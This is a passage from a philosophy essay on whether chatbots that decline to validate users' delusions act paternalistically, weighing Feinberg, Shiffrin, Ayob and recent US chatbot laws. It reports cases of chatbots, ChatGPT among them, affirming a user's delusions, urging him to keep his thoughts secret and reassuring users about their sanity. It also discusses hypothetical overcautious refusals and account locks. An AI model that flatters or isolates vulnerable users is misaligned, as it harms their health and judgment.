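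A company has to train its chatbot to respond in one way or another, so an agreeable chatbot is as much the result of its developer's decisions as a sceptical one. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend gentle steering of people's choices, make the same point about cafeterias, where somebody has to decide which food goes at eye level. Someone might object that chatbots used to agree with nearly everything, so a company that stops this takes away something its users already had. But having had the agreeable version first doesn't give users a better claim to it than to a more sceptical one.

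### Paternalism without force

These arguments assume that paternalism has to take something away from a person, such as an option or a thing he has a claim to. Several philosophers deny this.

In *Paternalistic Behavior* (1976), Bernard Gert and Charles Culver argued that paternalism needs neither coercion nor any limit on liberty. In one of their examples, a dying woman asks her doctor about her son, who has just died, and the doctor tells her that the son is doing well. The doctor does not stop her from doing anything, but he still treats her paternalistically because he breaks the moral rule against deceiving people, for her good and without her consent.

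On this account, a chatbot that openly declines to agree is not acting paternalistically, since no moral rule requires us to endorse other people's beliefs. A comforting lie fits the account of paternalism much better. If a company let its chatbot tell a frightened man that the Herd would protect him, because contradiction might upset him, it would be treating him as the doctor treated the dying woman. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that agreement is the respectful response to a delusion. It is less clear whether flat contradiction is paternalistic, because Gert's moral rules include one against causing pain, and a man who thinks he is saving Europe may be badly hurt to hear that he isn't.

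Under Seana Shiffrin's account, a company has a harder time avoiding the charge of paternalism. Her *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) defines paternalism largely by its motive. A person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgment for another's, on a matter that concerns his interests or properly lies within his control, because she thinks hers is better. Refusing to help can be paternalistic even when the other person has no claim on that help. For example, a friend acts paternalistically if she refuses to help you put up shelves because she thinks you rely on other people too much, but not if she refuses because she is tired.

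For Shiffrin, then, what matters is why the company withholds agreement, even though nobody owes it to the user. One possible reason is that the belief is false and the company does not want its product to assert falsehoods. That is a judgment about the company's own speech, which is its own business. Another is that the company thinks hearing agreement would be bad for this user and does not trust him to handle it. In that case, it substitutes its judgment for the user's on something that is his business. OpenAI's instruction to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress refers to the user's state of mind as well as the facts, so at least part of the motive is probably of this second kind.

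Still, I would not say that Shiffrin's account defeats the claim that declining interferes with nothing.

A refusal can be disrespectful without interfering with anything. Feinberg's test of voluntariness exists because overriding a choice is serious, and a company whose chatbot declines to validate a delusion overrides no choice. The user can still complain that the company looks down on his judgment. This complaint has some force if he is thinking clearly, and much less if he is deluded about the matter in question.

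Shiffrin's main example also supports the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, and critics call this paternalistic towards the people who signed them. Shiffrin replies that a court may not want to use its power to support exploitation, which is a reason about the court's own conduct. A company may likewise not want its product to take part in someone's breakdown.

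Other philosophers write about epistemic paternalism, which aims to improve people's beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), with the law of evidence as a main example. Judges may keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors, who would probably give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends the practice in a 2013 book of the same name, describes it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. He thinks people are too confident in their own judgment to correct all their errors unaided.

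A chatbot that declines to confirm the Herd does not withhold evidence from the user, because there is no evidence for the Herd. But suppose it refuses to explain how tariffs affect share prices, in case he builds the explanation into his delusion. The explanation is true, and he may want it for ordinary reasons. The chatbot is then doing what Goldman's judges do, and its refusal interferes with his inquiry. The same company could therefore be engaging in epistemic paternalism when its chatbot withholds facts connected with a belief, but not when the chatbot only refuses to endorse that belief.

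### Users with nobody else to talk to

The disapproving friend in Mill's discussion is one of many people in a man's life. Some chatbot users have few others to talk to, so a refusal may be far worse for them. If the only doctor on an island turns a patient away, she does him much more harm than one of fifty doctors in a city would. He might even have a claim on her help because he cannot go anywhere else.

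But that claim has limits. The island doctor may have to treat her patients, but she need not prescribe whatever they ask for. Similarly, a lonely user may have some claim that the company should not cut him off without warning, but his loneliness does not seem to give him a claim to be told that his neighbours are poisoning him.

Dependence matters more when a refusal comes with conditions. If a chatbot told a lonely user that it would stop talking to him unless he saw a psychiatrist, its maker would be using his loneliness as leverage. Dworkin counts imposing conditions as a clear case of interference, and Feinberg thought that pressure on someone in a weak position makes their choice less voluntary. The same condition might only be a nuisance to a user with friends and family.

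The Danish man was not isolated when he began using ChatGPT, but it encouraged him to keep his thoughts to himself. A company whose chatbot has helped to cut someone off from other people has little justification for also withdrawing the chatbot abruptly. It would do better to have the chatbot keep talking to him, acknowledge how he feels and stop agreeing with the delusions.

### From withheld agreement to a call to the family

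The mildest thing a chatbot can do is withhold agreement openly, as in the imagined reply about the Herd. This does not meet Dworkin's interference condition, so it is not paternalism by his definition, whatever the company's motive. Evasion is a less clear case. If a user sincerely asks whether his ideas sound like signs of illness and the chatbot gives a vague answer to spare his feelings, it may withhold information he has a right to, so saying less is not always the safer way to respect someone's freedom.

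Stating disagreement gives the user more to consider and leaves him free to ignore it. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, and he and Thaler call nudging a form of paternalism, but by their definition a nudge leaves every option open. Even if we called disagreement an interference, it would be the kind that soft paternalists accept most readily. Dworkin describes soft paternalism as permitting others to supply information and point out defects in a person's reasoning when he is not acting fully voluntarily. This permission does not cover disagreement that relies on lies. Arneson imagines someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to a woman so that she will not smoke. The exaggeration overrides her own weighing of the risks. A chatbot that invented a frightening statistic about psychosis to get a user to a clinic would do the same to him.

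A chatbot can change the subject openly or covertly. It may write that it can't help any further with the Herd and offer to go back to the thesis, which is a refusal like any other. If it instead steers the conversation elsewhere without saying so, the user can't object or take the question to someone else, because he doesn't know it has happened. This resembles the hidden sleeping pills. Covert steering hardly limits his liberty, but it bypasses his judgment, which makes it a mild interference with his autonomy.

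Whether ending the chat interferes with the user's choice depends on what he loses. If he can open a new conversation a moment later, the company has done little more than a friend who changes his mind about staying for another drink, and Mill would allow it. If he has paid for the service, or is halfway through some unrelated work, the company takes away something he had a reasonable claim to.

Locking the account is plainly an interference, because it would have cut the Danish man off from his thesis work and everyday tasks over one set of beliefs. The law has begun to recognise users' interest in keeping their access. Since October 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has required companies that sell AI subscriptions in the state to tell customers, before they sign up, whether the company may limit or end their access. This notice makes a later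 lock less surprising, but few customers will have thought about losing their account during a psychotic episode.

Telling a third party interferes with the user's choices the most. The company passes on private conversations without the user's consent, and the recipients may act on them. In Denmark, doctors could detain the man and sedate him against his will. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* nonetheless describes draft rules that would require companies to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact in cases of suicide or self-harm. If the user threatens someone else, Mill's harm principle may justify a report without any appeal to paternalism. If he endangers only himself, a report needs the full justification that Feinberg requires.

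A company interferes with a user's choice when it deceives him or takes away something he already had a claim to. Open refusal and honest disagreement do not interfere. Covert steering interferes slightly, ending a chat sometimes interferes, and locking an account or contacting the family always does. Premise 2 is true of withheld agreement because there is no interference to justify. For responses that do interfere, it is true only if the user's choice is substantially non-voluntary, and the company needs stronger evidence of this for more serious interference.

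### The chatbot as second party

In two-party cases, the state can protect one person by restraining another, as when it stops a doctor from prescribing a dangerous drug to a patient who wants it. Feinberg applied the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* to these cases, which means that someone who consents to a thing is not wronged by it. The state therefore has no grounds for stopping the doctor if the patient's consent is voluntary enough. Otherwise the consent does not count, and the doctor is harming the patient.

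When a deluded user asks for confirmation, he is in the patient's place and the company is in the doctor's. Feinberg asks whether the state may stop the company from supplying what the user wants. If the company declines of its own accord, this question doesn't arise. A person's consent may permit others to do something to him, but it does not oblige them to do it. For example, if a man freely agrees to fight a boxer and the boxer decides not to fight, the boxer has not interfered with the man's choice.

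The analysis also shifts the burden of justification to the company that confirms a delusion. If the user's request is not voluntary and confirmation harms him, a company that confirms his delusion wrongs him without his valid consent, whereas declining does nothing to him. Both conditions need evidence, but neither gives a reason to object to the refusal.

Feinberg's drug example might seem to count against this, because Richard Roe needs Dr Doe's signature. The state allows only doctors to prescribe, so the law backs her private refusal. No law gives a company the sole right to agree with people, and a user who does not get agreement from one chatbot can try another, or a forum, or a friend. Users would have fewer alternatives if a handful of large companies trained their models in the same way, but they could still turn to a forum or a friend.

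Feinberg's doctrine is about criminal law and was also never meant to settle how private parties should treat each other. Arneson can't find Feinberg taking a position on whether a private person may act for paternalistic reasons, as Sally's friend does, and is unsure how far Feinberg meant the ideal of personal sovereignty to reach. Understood as a moral right, sovereignty would bind individuals too, forbidding Arneson, for example, to hold back a brother who had voluntarily decided to jump off a roof. But even then the right protects people from restrictions of their liberty, so a company could violate it by locking accounts but not by merely declining to agree.

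### Private refusal and legal mandate

A law that forbade companies to affirm delusions would need a stronger defence than a single company's refusal, because it would remove the option everywhere and not only in that company's product. Dworkin calls a measure "impure" paternalism when it restricts one group for the good of another, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. He warned against treating such a ban as ordinary protection from harm, like a ban on pollution, because smokers could avoid the harm if they chose. The manufacturer can fairly reply that nobody is complaining about him. Dworkin thought that impure paternalism might need stronger reasons than the pure kind, because the people it restricts don't even have the comfort of knowing it is for their own good.

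Attorneys general from 42 US states and territories (2025) wrote to 13 companies in December 2025, urging them to act on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They blamed such outputs for deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis and a murder-suicide. They quoted chatbots reassuring people about their own sanity, including one that said "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". They also argued that these outputs "subvert or impair people's autonomy". This reverses the liberal objection, because it treats the agreeable chatbot as the one that interferes with choice.

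Their definition is much too broad for that argument. They call an output delusional if it is false or likely to mislead the user, and they include outputs in which the chatbot presents itself as human. A chatbot that gave someone the wrong time for a train would meet the definition, though it would hardly impair anyone's autonomy. The definition also covers only the chatbot's words, not the user's state of mind, so it can't distinguish a deluded man from a novelist who wants help with a plot about the Herd.

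The 16 demands differ in how far they interfere. Some only inform users, such as a permanent warning on the screen and a notice to anyone who has received a harmful output. These are similar to truth-in-advertising laws, which Dworkin's essay treats as no interference with the consumer's liberty. A recall of any product whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stem would restrict the company for the users' good. The attorneys general also want each company to publish a protocol on whether and when it will report conversations about illegal drug use, threats of violence or self-harm to mental health professionals, the police and parents. That demand affects users directly, though it does not list delusions.

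The letter has no legal force, but the attorneys general who signed it warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they asked companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. A company that retrains its chatbot after such a letter is not making an entirely private decision. The more it acts to satisfy officials, the more the chatbot's refusal resembles a state rule, and the more the state owes the public the justification that Dworkin asked for.

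No state law in force in early December 2026 seems to tell companies how a chatbot should answer an adult's delusional belief. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and to refer the user to help. Several also cover dangers such as severe emotional crises or violence to others. These provisions might apply to a user with delusions, but they may well not have applied to the Danish man, who was elated and threatened nobody.

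The laws that come closest to banning validation protect children. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it forbids companion chatbots to flatter users under 18 or encourage them to keep secrets. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in the article, doubts whether anyone can tell where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Connecticut's Act, from the same date, requires companies to prevent chatbots from praising minors excessively to keep them talking, or from isolating them from family and friends. For adults, the Act deals with suicide, self-harm and imminent violence. This division fits the liberal view fairly well, since Mill and Feinberg both allowed more protection for children.

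Adults may get similar protection through the courts. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under consumer protection laws, after Florida had sued in June. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists their allegations, including that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking. The states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Such an order would be a legal mandate, but the user's own good would not have to be its only justification. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about the product's safety, and a company can mislead customers whether or not they have delusions.

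## Does a delusion make a choice non-voluntary?

To justify locking a deluded user's account, a company needs the third premise, that his choice is substantially non-voluntary. For Feinberg, a delusion makes a choice less voluntary only if it explains that choice, so a deluded user may still make some choices voluntarily.

### Believing, asking and acting

The Danish man did not choose to believe in the Herd, and he could not have given the belief up at will, any more than you could decide to believe that you live in Peru. Most true beliefs are also unchosen, so if that were enough to justify interfering with a belief, everyone's beliefs would be open to interference. Feinberg's scale measures choices, so it doesn't apply to beliefs, and Mill's freedom of opinion covers deluded people too. We have some control over what we come to believe, because we choose whom to consult and what to check,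 but those choices are separate from the belief itself and can be more or less voluntary.

Asking ChatGPT for confirmation was one of these choices. Nobody made the man write, he knew that he was writing to a chatbot, and he enjoyed it. When he uploaded 200 pages of his diary, he apparently had no delusions yet, and wanting a psychological assessment from ChatGPT is at worst unwise. But when he sent messages from the locked ward, he was writing as a member of the Herd, and without the delusion he would have had nothing to confirm. So the same activity became less voluntary over about three months, probably with no single message at which it stopped being voluntary.

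His actions depended on the delusion more directly. If he had known that there was no Herd, he would presumably have stayed at home and worked on his thesis instead of going to the parliament and writing to politicians. Other choices he made at the time are harder to classify. He wanted to leave the ward, perhaps because he believed Europe needed him, but people without delusions also dislike locked wards. He never took his antipsychotic, but many patients without psychosis also don't take their medication.

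Asking a chatbot about a delusion may be more voluntary than acting on it. A man who asks whether his neighbours are poisoning him is checking his belief, as a careful person would. If he moves out to escape them, he has stopped checking. Some deluded users ask because they have doubts and others because they want agreement, and both may type the same words.

### Mistakes of fact

The simplest argument for the third premise treats a delusion as a mistake, like that of the man who salts his eggs with arsenic. The Danish man meant to offer politicians a reliable way of predicting the stock market. The one he offered was worthless, and he did not choose to offer a worthless one. A company can make this argument without psychiatry, because it only has to know that the Herd does not exist.

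Feinberg extended this kind of argument surprisingly far, to patients who still hold a false belief after their doctors have done everything they can to correct it. One of them does not want to die but refuses a treatment that would probably save him from death or irreparable injury, solely because he is convinced that it will make him impotent. Feinberg held that this refusal is not voluntary enough to count and that the doctor may treat him by force. He compared this to stopping a tea drinker who also does not want to die but sincerely insists that the arsenic in his cup is sugar.

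Feinberg reached the opposite conclusion when the stakes were lower. If a similar belief leads someone to stay out of a risky medical experiment, his refusal stands, because staying out is no more dangerous than ordinary life. If a patient accepts the least risky treatment available, but only because he wrongly thinks it will increase his potency, his consent probably stands too.

The argument does not require that a patient be mentally ill, so it applies to far more people than the deluded. A Jehovah's Witness might refuse a blood transfusion because he believes God forbids it. If he is wrong, he seems to be in the same position as the man who fears impotence, since he is about to die for a false belief and would accept the blood if he knew the truth. A woman who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it contains a tracking device is also making a mistake that could kill her, as is a man with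 treatable cancer who turns down surgery because he is sure that a special diet will cure him. If a stubborn and dangerous mistake is enough to make a choice non-voluntary, others may override all three, and people are free to act on false beliefs only when it is safe to do so.

Feinberg could limit the argument to mistakes that experts can identify, such as a mistake about whether a drug causes impotence. The argument would then no longer apply to the Jehovah's Witness, because nobody can establish what God forbids, but it would still apply to the other two. It would also no longer apply to some people with delusions, because a belief in a secret movement rooted in a force as old as the universe is about as hard to test as most theological beliefs.

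The argument also fails to cover many delusions, because a delusion need not be factually wrong. Fulford and Radoilska (2012), in *Three Challenges from Delusion for Theories of Autonomy*, describe a publican who was certain that his wife was unfaithful. His evidence included a change in her washing day and different cars parked in the street. His GP and a psychiatrist diagnosed delusions of infidelity, although both knew that she had recently had an affair. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* describes a similar patient, who suspected his spouse for six years and turned out to be at least partly right. It follows the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who held that a delusion may happen to be correct. Being right by luck hardly made the publican's choices more voluntary than those of a jealous man whose wife was faithful.

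Some delusions are value judgments. Fulford and Radoilska also describe a depressed postman who really had forgotten to give his children their pocket money, but who thought this was a terrible sin and told his partner that the family would be better off if he were dead. If he had tried to kill himself, a soft paternalist would want someone to stop him. He was arguably mistaken about what his death would do to his children, but that mistake seems to be only a result of what was wrong with him.

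### Impaired reasoning

The case of Daniel McNaughton shows the difference between a mistake and a delusion. In London in 1843, he shot Edward Drummond, the prime minister's secretary, mistaking him for the prime minister. He did it because of a delusion that the government was persecuting him. A sane assassin who shot the wrong man could not have expected to be acquitted for that mistake. But McNaughton's lawyer based the defence on the delusion, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

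A mistaken person can usually find out that he is mistaken, but a deluded person has lost much of this ability where his delusion is concerned. Feinberg's account of incapacity allows for this. Following Aristotle, he reduced the reasons for discounting someone's consent to two. Either the person couldn't help it, or he didn't really know what he was doing. Someone may not know what he is doing because another person lied to him, but his own condition may also stop him from avoiding false beliefs, understanding what they mean, or even caring what they are based on. Delusions fit this description almost by definition, because they are beliefs that stay fixed whatever the evidence.

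The difference between a mistake and a delusion affects what others may do. Telling someone the truth and letting him think about it is an easy and respectful remedy for a mistake. If he can take it in, there is rarely a reason to do more, and a chatbot that tells a user the truth is not interfering with him. Information helps much less when someone thinks the news contains messages for him, since he may read a denial as another message. So a soft paternalist who wants to justify real interference, such as locking an account, needs to show that the person's reasoning is impaired and that the impairment led to the dangerous choice. A false belief alone justifies only a short intervention when there is no time for a warning.

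This means giving up Feinberg's verdict on the patient who fears impotence, unless something besides stubbornness keeps him from understanding his doctors. I think we should accept this, because otherwise the soft paternalist has no good answer about the Jehovah's Witness. Under the stricter requirement, the Witness's refusal is fairly clearly voluntary. A typical Witness knows what doctors think, knows that he may die and can explain why he would still refuse the blood. His belief may be false, but he can still consider whether it is.

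The woman who refuses the vaccine is a harder case, because she may explain away every study she is shown, much as a deluded person would. But people usually believe conspiracy theories because they trust the wrong sources, and some give them up when they come to trust different ones. The soft paternalist has to distinguish people who refuse to change their minds from people who can't. The difference is one of degree, and a few conspiracy theorists may be closer to deluded than to stubborn.

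Courts have tried to draw the same distinction. Radoilska (2012), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on autonomy and mental disorder, discusses a 1997 English judgment about a patient with an extreme phobia of needles. The court held that a competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". It nevertheless overrode this patient's refusal of an anaesthetic injection, because the phobia had left her unable to decide. Radoilska argues that an irrational refusal and an incapable one can look the same, since the patient has no good reason in either case. The court conceded that irrationality may be a symptom of incompetence. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs such cases in England and Wales, treats people as unable to make a decision if they cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot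 communicate their decision.

### Reasoning well inside a delusion

Most delusions do not involve the general confusion that "impaired reasoning" suggests. Feinberg warned that many people we call mentally ill keep their intellectual capacities "altogether unimpaired". Some of these people have disturbed emotions but do not want to enter a hospital, and he did not think the state's power to look after the helpless gave it the right to lock them up.

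People can argue skilfully even within a delusion. Ayob, in *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Jaspers's observation that a deluded patient weighs arguments and counter-arguments "in the same way as if he were well". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Ayob also discusses, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality is the ability to reason consistently, and many people with schizophrenia use it to build a coherent system that accounts for every awkward fact. Epistemic rationality is the ability to form beliefs on the evidence and revise them when the evidence changes. Delusions damage epistemic rationality but may leave procedural rationality intact.

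The Danish man talked his way out of hospital while he was still psychotic, which required him to understand what psychiatrists look for and how his ideas appeared to them. He could reason well about how other people saw his beliefs, but he could not use that reasoning to give them up. The case for calling his choices non-voluntary therefore depends on epistemic rationality, and Ayob questions whether this kind of rationality has much to do with autonomy.

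### Living by one's own values

Ayob starts from an account of autonomy that many liberals find attractive because it does not require anyone to have good values. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, held that people govern themselves when they act on motives they endorse on reflection, whatever others think of those motives. An addict who hates his craving, for example, does not govern himself when he gives in to it.

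Delusions are a problem for this account because people often endorse them wholeheartedly. A defender might reply that these endorsements don't count because the illness has distorted them. Ayob asks what could justify this reply without assuming that some values are better than others, and finds that the obvious justifications fail.

The first possible reason to call a deluded choice non-voluntary is disease. If psychosis were a known malfunction of the brain, we could perhaps treat the delusion as foreign to the person. But Ayob argues that no biological theory identifies such a malfunction and explains how it would destroy a person's ability to govern himself.

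Epistemic irrationality looks more promising, but Ayob borrows an objection from the philosopher Adrienne Martin. A man might believe that trees speak to him and feel a deep communion with nature as a result. If he corrected his belief, he would have to give up the communion, which he values more than almost anything. Forcing the evidence on him would bring him closer to the truth but further from living by his values. Martin concludes that someone can lack rational capacity and still be autonomous. Ayob thinks we can deny this only by ranking rationality above meaning, fulfilment and everything else people care about. This ranking is a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better whether or not the person values them, and a value-neutral account was supposed to avoid perfectionism.

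Ayob also thinks it would be unfair to single out deluded people, because ordinary people reason badly in the same ways. According to Bermúdez, deluded patients tend not to consider that they might be wrong, to ignore or filter out contrary evidence, and to overlook how likely the thing they are explaining was to happen anyway. Psychologists have found all of these habits in healthy people, some of whom hold very strange beliefs. If we consider a healthy person autonomous when an emotional need keeps him attached to a bizarre belief, it seems arbitrary to treat an equally attached deluded person differently.

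The remaining candidate is the strange experience from which many delusions begin, such as a feeling that everything has become significant. Ayob replies that people interpret these experiences differently. Some find them terrifying and can no longer cope, while others find that they make sense of their lives. One former psychiatric patient still regarded her episode as a mystical experience more than eight years later. Severe distress can undermine someone's control over her life, but bereavement can cause such distress too, so the loss of control comes from the distress and not the delusion as such.

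Ayob concludes that a delusion does not necessarily undermine autonomy. I think this is right, but most delusions could still undermine autonomy in most of the choices people base on them. That would be enough for the third premise if it makes no claim about every deluded user.

Ayob passes too quickly over one way to connect evidence with autonomy. The man with the arsenic needs a true belief about the white powder because he wants to season his eggs and stay alive, not because others have imposed an ideal of rationality on him. Likewise, the Danish man needed to know whether his method worked because he wanted to protect Europe. Evidence mattered to him because of his own aims, even if he didn't value rationality for its own sake. A value-neutral liberal can say this without ranking anyone's values.

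The man who talks to trees is different because the belief is part of what he values. Feinberg would leave him alone anyway, since talking to trees is harmless. But suppose the trees told him to stop eating. If he understood that he would starve and thought the communion worth it, he would be like the Jehovah's Witness. If he thought the trees would feed him, he would be like the man with the arsenic. Ayob's argument protects him only in the first case.

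Ayob's comparison with ordinary people is also open to doubt. In a note, Ayob grants that it would take a careful study of both groups to show that their irrationality is equally deep. And even if some healthy people are as unable to revise a belief as a deluded person is, it doesn't follow that the deluded person's dangerous choices are voluntary, since the healthy people's may not be either.

### A man who had walked with angels

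Ayob's best evidence is the real case of Rod Harvey, who was diagnosed with manic depression in the late 1980s. Over the next two decades, he had episodes in which he felt intensely alive and in communion with angels. He limited his mood-stabilising medication to keep these experiences, though he knew that he took risks when he was manic. When a television interviewer asked whether he regretted having been born with the illness, he answered, "Not for a second."

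If delusions made every choice connected to them non-voluntary, Harvey's decision about his medication would be non-voluntary too, which is very hard to believe. He made it when he was well, with about twenty years of experience, and he acknowledged its downsides. His decision is better informed than most people's decisions about their health. A doctor who overrode it for Harvey's own good would be a hard paternalist.

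But Harvey can endorse the angels without endorsing everything he might do when he sees them. Suppose that during an episode he climbed onto a roof because he thought the angels would catch him. He accepted some general risk when he limited his medication, but he did not choose to fall off a building. Because death is irreversible, Feinberg's standard of voluntariness would also be at its highest. A friend could pull him back and still respect his decision about the pills.

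The Danish man is an easier case, because within three weeks of leaving hospital he understood that he had been ill. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* helps describe the difference. We can judge people mistaken by their own standards or by standards that come entirely from outside. A doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood because society thinks the patient's religion is false uses an outside standard. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with a rider who is paralysed in a fall and asks for his ventilator to be switched off. Two years earlier, the rider had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who resists the request can appeal to values the rider has held for years.

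Feinberg would not necessarily side with the intern, because the rider is competent and people may change their minds. A deluded user's choices, however, should be judged by the user's own standard. The Danish man's messages to politicians were a mistake given what he cared about before and after the episode, but Harvey's low dose was not a mistake given what he cared about when he was well. The best evidence of the Danish man's own standard came when he looked back, too late to help anyone decide whether to stop him.

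### Accounts that require good reasoning

Other philosophers reject Ayob's starting point. Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues, in a 2009 article that Ayob criticises, take the norms of psychiatric practice as fixed and look for a conception of autonomy that would justify them. They conclude that this conception must be value-laden. Susan Wolf built such a conception, in which people are autonomous only if they can respond to what is true and good. Her account easily covers the postman, who had his facts right but could no longer judge how much a few coins mattered.

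A soft paternalist should hesitate to accept this much. If a choice belongs to someone only when they respond properly to what is good, Feinberg's tribunal will end up judging whether choices are wise, which he did not allow. Fulford and Radoilska quote Isaiah Berlin's warning that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can bully and oppress that person in its name. They also mention Soviet psychiatrists who diagnosed political dissidents with "delusions of reconstruction".

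It is also unclear why we should treat psychiatric practice as the fixed point, since it may be wrong. We can condemn the postman's choice by his own values, without relying on that practice. He loved his children and, once he recovered, would presumably have been horrified by the idea of leaving them fatherless over their pocket money.

Fulford and Radoilska start from clinical cases. They treat autonomy as the ability to act on one's intentions over time, and ask what a theory would have to explain if delusions are the clearest case of autonomy breaking down, such as why delusions excuse people more completely than compulsions do. One of their patients, a solicitor's clerk, needed up to twenty minutes to leave home because he kept going back to check the lock. He called his urges "completely ridiculous" and asked for help. A shopkeeper with severe depression believed that he had caused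 a war in the Balkans and did not think anything was wrong with his mind. The clerk's illness interfered with what he wanted to do, while the shopkeeper's gave him guilt that he might act on.

But they do not think this holds for every delusion. An American lawyer they call Simon faced a malpractice suit from a group of colleagues. He prayed over an open Bible, and when candle wax ran onto the pages, he took the marks for messages from God. He came to believe that he was "the living son of David". By the standard diagnostic tools this was a delusion, but it gave him the confidence to fight the case. He defended himself, won, and became richer and better known. Because his work improved, he did not meet the American diagnostic manual's criteria for schizophrenia, which require a decline in functioning.

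If Simon was autonomous and the shopkeeper was not, the difference must be something other than the presence of a delusion. Fulford and Radoilska suggest that clinicians implicitly use a standard of success. They consider three versions of it. The first is whether the person succeeds by his society's standards, but this would let majorities treat unpopular ways of life as illnesses. The second is whether his goals are worth pursuing, but this would again require us to judge his values. The third is whether his beliefs help or hinder him in pursuing the goals he has set himself.

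They also reject this last version, which is based on the person's own goals, because those goals may come from outside pressure, as when someone absorbs others' contempt for people like him. This objection is serious, and it applies with some force to a man whose mission took shape in correspondence with a chatbot. Still, this version comes closest to what Feinberg needs. It also gives plausible verdicts, since Simon's belief helped him do what he set out to do and the Danish man's did not.

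Success cannot be the only test of whether a choice is a person's own, because people can succeed by luck. Fulford and Radoilska borrow an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a hidden helper steps in whenever someone is about to believe something false. That person's beliefs all turn out true, but she is not in control of them. A choice can also turn out badly and still be the person's own.

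### One choice at a time

Feinberg's discussion of competence suggests that we should judge voluntariness choice by choice. He pointed out that someone a court has declared incompetent to manage daily life may still be able to make a valid will, because that requires only a few abilities, such as knowing what one owns and who one's family are. Some people with very serious impairments also have lucid intervals. He treated psychosis, mania and similar conditions as signs that a person may not understand or control what he is doing, not as conditions that in themselves make choices non-voluntary.

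Under the "insane delusion" doctrine in the law of wills, a court can set aside a will that a delusion produced, even if the person who made it was otherwise competent. If a woman disinherits her son because of a delusion that he is trying to kill her, the court may refuse to enforce the will. If she has the same delusion about a neighbour and leaves her money to her children as she always intended, the delusion is irrelevant. *The Empire of Illness* (2007), an American law review article, proposes bringing this doctrine into medicine, so that doctors would assess whether a patient's decision is voluntary as well as whether the patient is competent.

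By the same test, the Danish man's messages to the politicians were non-voluntary, because he wouldn't have sent them without the delusion. But the test gives no reason to doubt that most of his choices that week about his thesis, his girlfriend or his meals were voluntary. Ayob cites similar evidence from a study by Owen, Szmukler and colleagues, which found that some patients detained in hospital under the Mental Health Act in England and Wales still had the capacity to make decisions.

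A delusion about the Herd mainly affects choices that involve the Herd, but the racing thoughts and soaring mood of mania can affect almost any decision. Feinberg thought that consent given in such a state may not reflect what the person wants once he returns to normal. The Danish man was both manic and deluded, so his choices may have been less voluntary, across a wider range of decisions, than those of someone with a single fixed delusion and a steady mood. His case is therefore limited evidence about delusion alone.

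Asking for confirmation remains the hardest of his choices to judge, because Feinberg's standard depends on what the person risks. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg thought that Mill probably meant to protect even some substantially non-voluntary choices, such as a neurotic man's choice of a wife who will satisfy his neurotic needs and make him miserable. If a chatbot's agreement only wasted an evening, a request for it could be the product of a delusion and still be voluntary enough. If the agreement strengthens a delusion or keeps a manic man awake, the request has to meet a higher standard, and a request that depends entirely on the delusion will probably fail it. The third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, which concerns how much harm validation does. Even when a user's question about the Herd fails the test, his next question, about his thesis bibliography,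 may pass it easily.

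## Does the chatbot's own agreement make the choice less voluntary?

The Danish man's requests for confirmation became less voluntary during the same months that ChatGPT was confirming his ideas. His delusion was a fault in his own thinking, but the chatbot may have helped to cause it. Someone who is given a wrong map and walks onto a rotten bridge has not chosen to fall, even if he is thinking clearly. A chatbot that always agrees with a user might mislead him in a similar way, even though nobody at the company wants to deceive him.

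### Mistakes that someone else causes

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg spent several chapters on how another person's actions can make consent fail, most plainly through fraud. He counted a swindler's lies about what his victim stands to gain as manipulation, because the swindler turns her own traits against her, such as trustfulness or greed. A chatbot's agreement works on similar traits. The Danish man felt that ChatGPT knew him, and each confirming reply strengthened that feeling. But a swindler knows he is lying, while a developer that rewards the answers people like does not set out to make anyone believe in the Herd.

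Feinberg used the case of Arthur Baldwin, who owned a topless bar in Memphis, to discuss whether a deceiver's intention matters. An undercover policeman took a job at the bar, became Baldwin's driver, looked after his child and lived in his house for six months, until he found white powder on a dresser and had it analysed. The courts upheld Baldwin's conviction for cocaine possession, partly because he had invited the man in and so accepted the risk. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman objected that being tricked by the police is different from having bad luck with a disloyal friend.

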